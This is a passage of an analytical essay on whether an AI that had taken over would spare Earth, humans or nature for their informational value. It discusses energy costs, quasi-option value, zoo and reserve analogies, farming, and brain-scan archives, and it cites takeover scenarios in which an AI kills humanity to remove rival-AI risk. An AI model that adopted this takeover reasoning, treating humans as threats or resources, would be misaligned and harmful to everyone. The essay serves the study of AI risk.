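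Yudkowsky and Soares note that a hole in a Dyson sphere would be hard to keep aligned with Earth, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. The AI could instead leave a whole band empty along the plane of Earth's orbit. If we treat the Sun as a point, that band would let through about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, or 94,000 times as much as Earth intercepts, although collectors farther out could catch some of the light that missed Earth.

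The collectors would also give off infrared radiation. If a sphere inside Earth's orbit radiated all the energy it absorbed evenly in every direction, Earth would receive about as much energy from the sphere as from sunlight through the hole. That would warm Earth by roughly 50°C, unless the AI aimed the radiation elsewhere.

A sphere outside Earth's orbit would send heat inwards. Peters's partial sphere, 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, would warm Earth by less than 3°C. Thompson's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* gives a figure of 140°C for large complete spheres. An AI that wanted to keep the biosphere might therefore have to control Earth's temperature as well as let sunlight through.

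Keeping only the people would take far less energy than sparing the whole Earth. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Greenblatt warns that an AI with very little motivation to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and put people in a shelter, or scan their brains and keep them as software. He thinks keeping people only as software might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources.

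### Could humans get in the way?

Soares's other reason to expect extinction is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to watch them closely enough to prevent that.

Even a small risk of this kind could outweigh the value of the sunlight. If leaving people free added a one-in-a-million chance that an AI controlling the solar system would lose everything, its expected loss would be about 2,000 times the value of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

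Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion. Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, added that several superintelligent police for every person would use little energy compared with the people themselves.

This is a good answer for an AI that already controls the solar system, but a weaker AI in the middle of a takeover might have no such police. Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. He doubts that a very small motivation to keep humans alive would prevent many of those deaths.

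The risk that people could build a rival AI gives an AI a reason to remove them but keep nature. The need for sunlight and a stable climate counts more against keeping nature, since people could survive in a shelter but most ecosystems couldn't.

### Would an AI care even a little?

If sparing Earth would take so few resources, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AI has any reason to do so. Christiano thinks it might well have one. He observes that most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many goals, including preserving the environment and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

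Soares agreed that an AI might care slightly about something *like* humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation. He compared this with people who preserve nature but alter it to end the suffering of wild animals.

Soares and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. Soares was explaining why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and he said he was not confident that humanity would get no future at all. Christiano mainly doubted that an AI would be completely indifferent. Shulman objected that Soares's account of indifference left out the instrumental value that humans might have for trade and science. That value would include the information an AI could get from humans, but nobody in the exchange estimated how large it would be.

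Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about a 70% chance that it would have such a motivation and that this would be enough to protect them from industrial expansion. The possible motives he lists include the AI's own preferences and rewards from other powerful beings, such as aliens, but he doesn't mention curiosity or the need for data. A commenter on his post thought there was no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little.

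Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points, the takeover itself for about 5, and AIs that actively want people dead or drastically altered for about 4. As he says, these are guesses about a speculative subject. They show that someone can believe sparing Earth would take very few resources and still expect billions of deaths.

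### Waiting to find out

An AI would have to decide what to do with Earth while still learning what Earth was worth, and it might not be able to undo the decision. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has a value of its own in this situation, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected gain from waiting to learn more instead of committing now to either destroying something or preserving it forever, whichever is better.

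Suppose that destroying Earth gains an AI 1 unit of value, while preserving it keeps a 1% chance of information worth 500 units. If the AI has to choose once and for all, preservation is better, because its expected value is 5. But if the AI first scans Earth and captures 90% of that information, it keeps the scan whether or not it then destroys Earth. Preservation now offers only a 1% chance of a further 50 units, an expected value of 0.5, so destruction is better.

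But this assumes that an AI that waits can never collect the gain of 1. Suppose instead that it can wait until it knows whether the information is there, and destroy Earth if it isn't. If the delay reduces the gain from 1 to 0.9, waiting after the scan is worth

0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1.39

| | Destroy Earth now | Preserve it forever | Wait and see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 1 | 5 | 5.89 |
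| Scan captures 90% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.39 |

With the scan, the quasi-option value is 0.39, the difference between 1.39 and 1. Waiting is still the best choice unless the delay loses about half the gain.

Even so, 99 times out of 100 the AI finds nothing and destroys Earth. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann warn against confusing quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth if the ecosystem survives. It gives the AI a reason to delay destroying Earth, but the delay may be short.

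However, the AI could keep postponing the decision. Suppose each century brings a new 1% chance of information worth 50, and each century of waiting loses the AI 0.1. The expected value of the information is 0.5 a century, so the AI would never destroy Earth. But if it found nothing for a long time, it would probably lower its estimate of the chance, and below 0.2% Earth would no longer be worth keeping.

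Quasi-option value also depends on how the AI learns. Fisher and Hanemann point out that if developing a place is the only way to get the information, the case for some development gets stronger. Their example is drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. An AI that wanted to know what lay deep in Earth's mantle might have to dig, though not necessarily everywhere. But studying the medicinal properties of rainforest plants doesn't require clearing the forest, so an AI could learn a great deal about living things without destroying them.

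An AI would also have little reason to wait if its records were good enough to rebuild Earth. *Epistle to the successor*, an appeal addressed to a future superintelligence, suggests that its reader might be able to resurrect humanity's ecosystem, but that preserving the original could take fewer resources. If the AI's records left out the relationships between species, the rebuilt Earth could look right but lack information the AI might have learned from the original.

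In practice, quasi-option value may be modest. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified conserving more of Costa Rica's forests, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

An AI would probably gain most from sparing Earth at the start, when it knew least about living things and so had the most to learn from them. But that is probably also when it would have the most use for Earth's resources and the most to fear from humans and rival AIs. The small sacrifice required to spare Earth would therefore protect living things only if they offered the AI something valuable that its records didn't capture, and if the sacrifice stayed small during its early expansion.

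## If diversity were kept for its information, in what form would it survive?

An AI that kept living things for their information would have to choose how to keep them, and the most informative arrangement might be terrible to live in. The table lists five possibilities, roughly from most freedom to least.

| Outcome | What survives | How the beings in it would fare |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed development | Whole societies and ecosystems, free to change | As well or as badly as they would without the AI, which never helps |
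| Managed reserve | The populations the AI chooses, on the land it chooses | Perhaps safe and comfortable, but not in control of their future |
| Experimental subjects | Whatever the experiments need | Some well, some very badly |
| Occasional simulations | Copies of minds or societies, while the AI runs them | Unknown, since the copies might not be conscious |
| Stored records | Descriptions | Nobody is alive unless the AI revives them |

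An AI could mix these, for example by leaving one forest alone, experimenting on another and storing records of both.

### Leaving a planet alone

The best case for freedom comes from attempts to explain why we have never met aliens. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent aliens may be almost everywhere and may have set us aside in something like a wilderness area or zoo. He predicted that we will never find them, because they don't want us to and have the technology to prevent it (quoted in Nielsen 2015, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*).

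Aliens who wanted information would have a good reason to hide. Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, thought that an advanced civilisation could gain little from us except whatever we work out for ourselves. Giving us all its knowledge would "abort" our development, because we would spend our time absorbing what it already knew instead of producing ideas it could learn from. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Prime Directive* (2015), the astronomer Robert Rood also said that new ideas are all we could offer.

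In 1987 Martyn Fogg extended this to the whole galaxy with his interdict hypothesis. He argued that the first civilisations probably filled the galaxy long before humans existed. Once they had run out of empty territory, knowledge became their most valuable resource, and they agreed to leave planets with life alone as sources of knowledge. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) notes that Carl Sagan and others criticised such ideas for making no testable predictions, since sufficiently powerful aliens could hide all the evidence.

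John Smart's *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) gives a different reason for silence. Smart proposes that advanced civilisations retreat into ever smaller and denser computers, and eventually into something like black holes, where they may merge. Before then, the distances between stars make conversation impractical, so a civilisation could only send one-way messages. But civilisations that received the same message would develop more similarly and have less to contribute to the merger. Mature civilisations might therefore consider it wrong to send any. By this reasoning, a young civilisation is worth protecting for what it might become, even if it knows nothing useful yet. The argument depends, however, on a very speculative account of where civilisations end up.

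Observers like these don't have to be kind, and they wouldn't seem kind to anyone who knew about them. A rule against sharing knowledge would also stop them from sharing medicine. If aliens were watching in the 1340s, they let the Black Death kill at least a third of Europe.

The protection may not last, either. William Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, tries to predict how aliens would behave from two goals that almost any intelligent agent would have, survival and resources:

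1. Moving matter between stars takes too much energy to be worthwhile, so the resource that aliens want from other planets is information.
2. Planets with civilisations are rich in information, but they are also the likeliest source of a threat to the aliens' existence.
3. The aliens therefore hide near such planets and gather information, since contact would expose them and make what they are collecting less original.
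4. When a civilisation becomes too dangerous, they destroy it.

Lane makes a good case that even a backward planet could be worth studying for a long time. George de Mestral invented Velcro after burdock seeds stuck to his socks, and on a planet without hooked seeds perhaps nobody would have thought of it. Lane compares such a planet to a well that keeps producing, and points out that two thousand years of study might seem brief to aliens. But the aliens weigh what they still expect to learn against the risk of waiting, and Lane thinks rapid progress in AI could soon make us a threat.

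### What carries over to an AI that arises on Earth

Some objections to the zoo hypothesis matter less for AI. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) describes a problem raised by Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch. All the civilisations in the galaxy would have to keep the same rules, possibly for billions of years. A superintelligence in sole control of Earth wouldn't need anyone's agreement. (If several shared the planet, those that used up their reserves could outgrow those that didn't.)

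*Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) asks why aliens who arrived long ago would have bothered to hide from microbes, dinosaurs and trees. This is reassuring about wild places, because an AI could watch a forest openly without spoiling what it was observing, as long as it didn't physically damage anything.

Human originality is harder to protect. People who had built a superintelligence would know about it, and many would have been asking AIs for ideas for years. To study a civilisation that had developed without its influence, the AI would have to start one, perhaps by raising children who never heard of it, which would be a drastic experiment on people.

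The AI could also leave alone the few peoples who already live in isolation, such as the Sentinelese, whom Indian law protects by keeping visitors several kilometres away from North Sentinel Island. People disagree about whether isolation is good for them. *The Prime Directive* reports that two anthropologists argued in *Science* that well-designed contact can be quite safe, and that another group called the idea dangerous.

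Three other differences make an AI on Earth less likely than Lane's aliens to leave us alone:

- **Distance.** The aliens leave Earth's matter where it is because it isn't worth transporting. An AI on Earth could use it on the spot.
- **Familiarity.** Burdock seeds would be news to the aliens, but the AI would probably have read about them during its training.
- **Danger.** Lane's aliens attack when a civilisation is about to become a threat. Humans who had just built one superintelligence would already have passed that point, and the AI would be living among them.

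Undisturbed development is therefore the least likely of the five outcomes for humanity as a whole, at least while the AI is vulnerable. It is more plausible for a coral reef, because a reef can't build a rival.

### Reserves

In the reserves that Musk offered as a hopeful comparison, chimpanzees get the land that people are willing to give up. The British colonial government made Gombe, the best-known example, a game reserve in 1943. It became a Tanzanian national park in 1968, after Jane Goodall's research had made its chimpanzees famous. People protect such places for several reasons, including science, tourism and affection for the animals.

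This hasn't been enough to stop the decline. Gombe had perhaps 120 to 150 chimpanzees in the 1960s and has had around 100 in recent decades. They have lost forest outside the park and died of diseases, some probably caught from people. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the number of western chimpanzees, one of the four subspecies, fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2014.

Better evidence for Musk's side comes from Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire. In 2011 Geneviève Campbell and colleagues reported that chimpanzees and other primates were more common around a long-running research station than elsewhere in the park, apparently because the presence of researchers studying them kept poachers away.

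A superintelligence would also be much better than a park ranger at stopping poachers and epidemics. The chimpanzees have declined mostly because of pressure from people whom the reserves' managers don't control, so their decline is weak evidence of what a determined AI could achieve. It is better evidence of what happens when the powerful care a little about a species but much more about other uses for its land.

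In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes a zookeeper scenario. The institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* summarises it as one in which an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark thinks the AI might do this for much the same reason that we keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. He adds that we design zoos for the happiness of visitors rather than pandas, so he expects human life there would be less fulfilling than it could be.

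Still, a reserve could be comfortable. An AI that wanted to see a wide range of human art and thought would have reason to keep people healthy and educated, since sick and hungry people have less time for either. Some people would probably prefer this to their present lives, though they would lose any say in whether it continued.

### Farms and laboratories

Wild junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, lay perhaps 10 to 15 eggs a year. Farmers have bred hens that lay about 300, as well as meat birds with breasts so heavy that some can't walk. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that valued people only for what they produced would similarly breed and house them for output. It might also decide who could have children with whom, as farmers do with cattle.

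More than 25 billion chickens are alive today, compared with at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Being useful to humans can evidently increase a species' numbers far more than being interesting to them, but it has done little for the chickens' welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that farms treat hens better only when somebody with power cares about hens. The farms may also be temporary. Companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows.

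The comparison is strongest for an AI that wants a product, such as jokes or true statements, and weaker for one that wants to know how people live, because captivity changes what it is trying to study. In 2016 Lalit Beura and colleagues found that ordinary laboratory mice have immune systems like those of newborn humans. Mice from pet shops, which had been exposed to many more germs, had immune systems closer to those of adult humans. An AI that wanted to understand politics would learn very little from people in pens. It would have a reason to leave at least some people free to argue, organise and make mistakes, but that would not give it a reason to prevent their wars.

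American laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis for decades because their similarity to humans made them very informative. In 2011 a panel of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that most research on chimpanzees was no longer necessary, largely because scientists had alternatives. In 2015 the National Institutes of Health announced that it would retire the last of its research chimpanzees. The government pays for retired chimpanzees to live in a sanctuary because people thought it owed them that. An AI interested only in data would have had no reason to feed them after the research ended.

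An AI could also experiment on whole planets. Ball's *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1985) lists, as one possible explanation for the aliens' silence, a "Petri-dish Hypothesis" that we are an experiment in their laboratory. According to Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017), even a civilisation that never left its home system might build worlds and watch life, intelligence and civilisation develop on them. Such worlds would make the original Earth less special, and some could be miserable by design, like the control groups that Scott Alexander imagines.

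### Simulations and files

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, but they can't rule out exceptions they consider exotic. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that occasionally runs copies of human minds in a controlled setting. An AI with a planet-sized computer could easily run them. If the copies were conscious, a pause of a million years between runs wouldn't trouble them, because they wouldn't notice it. But the AI could also start the same person from the same moment a thousand times and put them through something different each time.

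*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes survival as a record in more detail. In the ending where the United States and China race to build AI, the AI expands around humans for a few months and then kills them with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. The same archive holds genomes of Earth's plants and animals, with brain scans where appropriate.

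The AI in that ending also keeps human-like creatures that it has engineered to sit in office-like surroundings and enthusiastically approve of everything it does. The scenario compares their relation to humans with that of corgis to wolves. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's farm, except that the AI keeps these creatures for their approval.

An information seeker could store a lot of information about people in very little material, and the stored copies wouldn't need food. Suppose a useful brain scan takes a petabyte (a million gigabytes), which is only a guess. Researchers have stored data in DNA at about 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, scans of everyone alive would weigh about 38 tonnes, roughly a ten-millionth as much as the people themselves.

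A good enough archive preserves the chance of bringing back what it records. In 2020 scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells that a zoo had frozen in 1988, recovering genetic variation that the living population had lost. But they needed a living ferret to carry the pregnancy. For archived people, much would depend on whether the AI ever had a reason to revive them, and on whether a revived copy is the same person, which philosophers dispute.

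### Evidence about aliens, and goods to trade with them

Several people have written directly to a future superintelligence in the hope that it will read their reasons for sparing us. Alexey Turchin published a message to any future AI, and James Miller and colleagues published an appeal in 2023. Two arguments of this kind concern aliens. Humans might help the AI predict what other civilisations are like, and aliens might want to trade for humans or for information about them. (A superintelligence would probably think of such arguments itself, so a written appeal matters most if it reaches an AI that is still deciding what to value.)

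Humanity is only one example of a civilisation, which limits what it can show about others. Suppose the AI starts out thinking that the share of peaceful civilisations is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If it judges that humanity was peaceful, its average estimate of that share rises from 50% to 67%. Learning every detail of human history might show it *why* we were peaceful, which could be more useful, but watching us for another thousand years wouldn't give it a second example.

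The AI would presumably care most about how a civilisation comes to build a superintelligence, and what kind it builds, because the AI would have to deal with the result. On Earth that would already have happened, so records of the period would hold most of the evidence. People who lived on afterwards would mainly show how a civilisation behaves under an AI's control.

Trade with aliens would favour keeping records over living people even more strongly. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most plausible way for humans to live on after a superintelligence takes over is for its probes to meet distant aliens who buy a copy of Earth's records and run digital humans for their own purposes. They don't consider this a happy ending. The AI could sell the same file to every civilisation it met, and a file would be much easier to send than a person. It would also be easier to preserve until a sale. *AI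 2027* suggests that the nearest aliens may be tens of millions of light years away, so living humans would have to survive far longer than our species has existed before anyone could make an offer.

Records would be less useful to the AI than living people and nature in two cases. First, a buyer might suspect that the records were forged, since a superintelligence could easily invent a plausible civilisation. A living planet, with its fossils and billions of related genomes, would be harder to fake, although an AI that could build worlds might manage that too. Second, a buyer might care what happened to us. Aliens who wanted to deal only with AIs that had treated their makers well wouldn't accept brain scans as evidence of good treatment, and might take them as evidence of murder. This would give the AI a reason to keep people alive and reasonably happy, but that reason would be its reputation,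 not what it could learn from them.

### How small a sample would do?

An AI that did want living humans might not want many. For genetic variety, a few dozen would capture most of what there is. A random group of N people contains on average a share of

1 − 1/(2N)

of the population's genetic variation, measured by how often two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ. Fifty people would therefore hold 99% of it. They would miss most rare variants, though. If one copy of a gene in a thousand has a particular mutation, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the fifty carries it.

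A small population also loses genetic variation over time, because some gene variants, by chance, aren't passed on. Fifty people who bred at random would lose about 1% of their variation each generation, and half of it in about 1,700 years. Five hundred people would take about 17,000 years to lose half. The AI could slow this loss with frozen cells, so it would rarely need more than a village-sized population for genetic reasons alone.

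Preserving cultures would take more people. There are about 7,000 living languages, and keeping 500 speakers of each would take 3.5 million people, or 0.04% of humanity. But 500 people can't maintain everything that a large society does. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, has produced a Nobel laureate in literature, but it depends on other countries for its computer chips. An AI that was curious about stories could keep just a few small countries, but to study world trade it would have to keep a global economy.

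Ecosystems may be the hardest to shrink. In an experiment near Manaus in Brazil, ranchers clearing the Amazon left isolated patches of forest for biologists to study. Gonçalo Ferraz and colleagues reported in 2003 that patches of 100 hectares lost half of their understorey bird species in less than 15 years. They estimated that slowing the loss tenfold would take a thousand times as much land. If that rule held at larger scales, a reserve of 100,000 hectares would lose half of these species within 150 years, and one of 100 million hectares, about the size of Egypt, would lose half within 1,500 years.

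An AI could keep more species on less land by moving birds between patches and breeding the rare ones. It could learn a lot about birds from this managed collection, but much less about how a forest works when nobody manages it.
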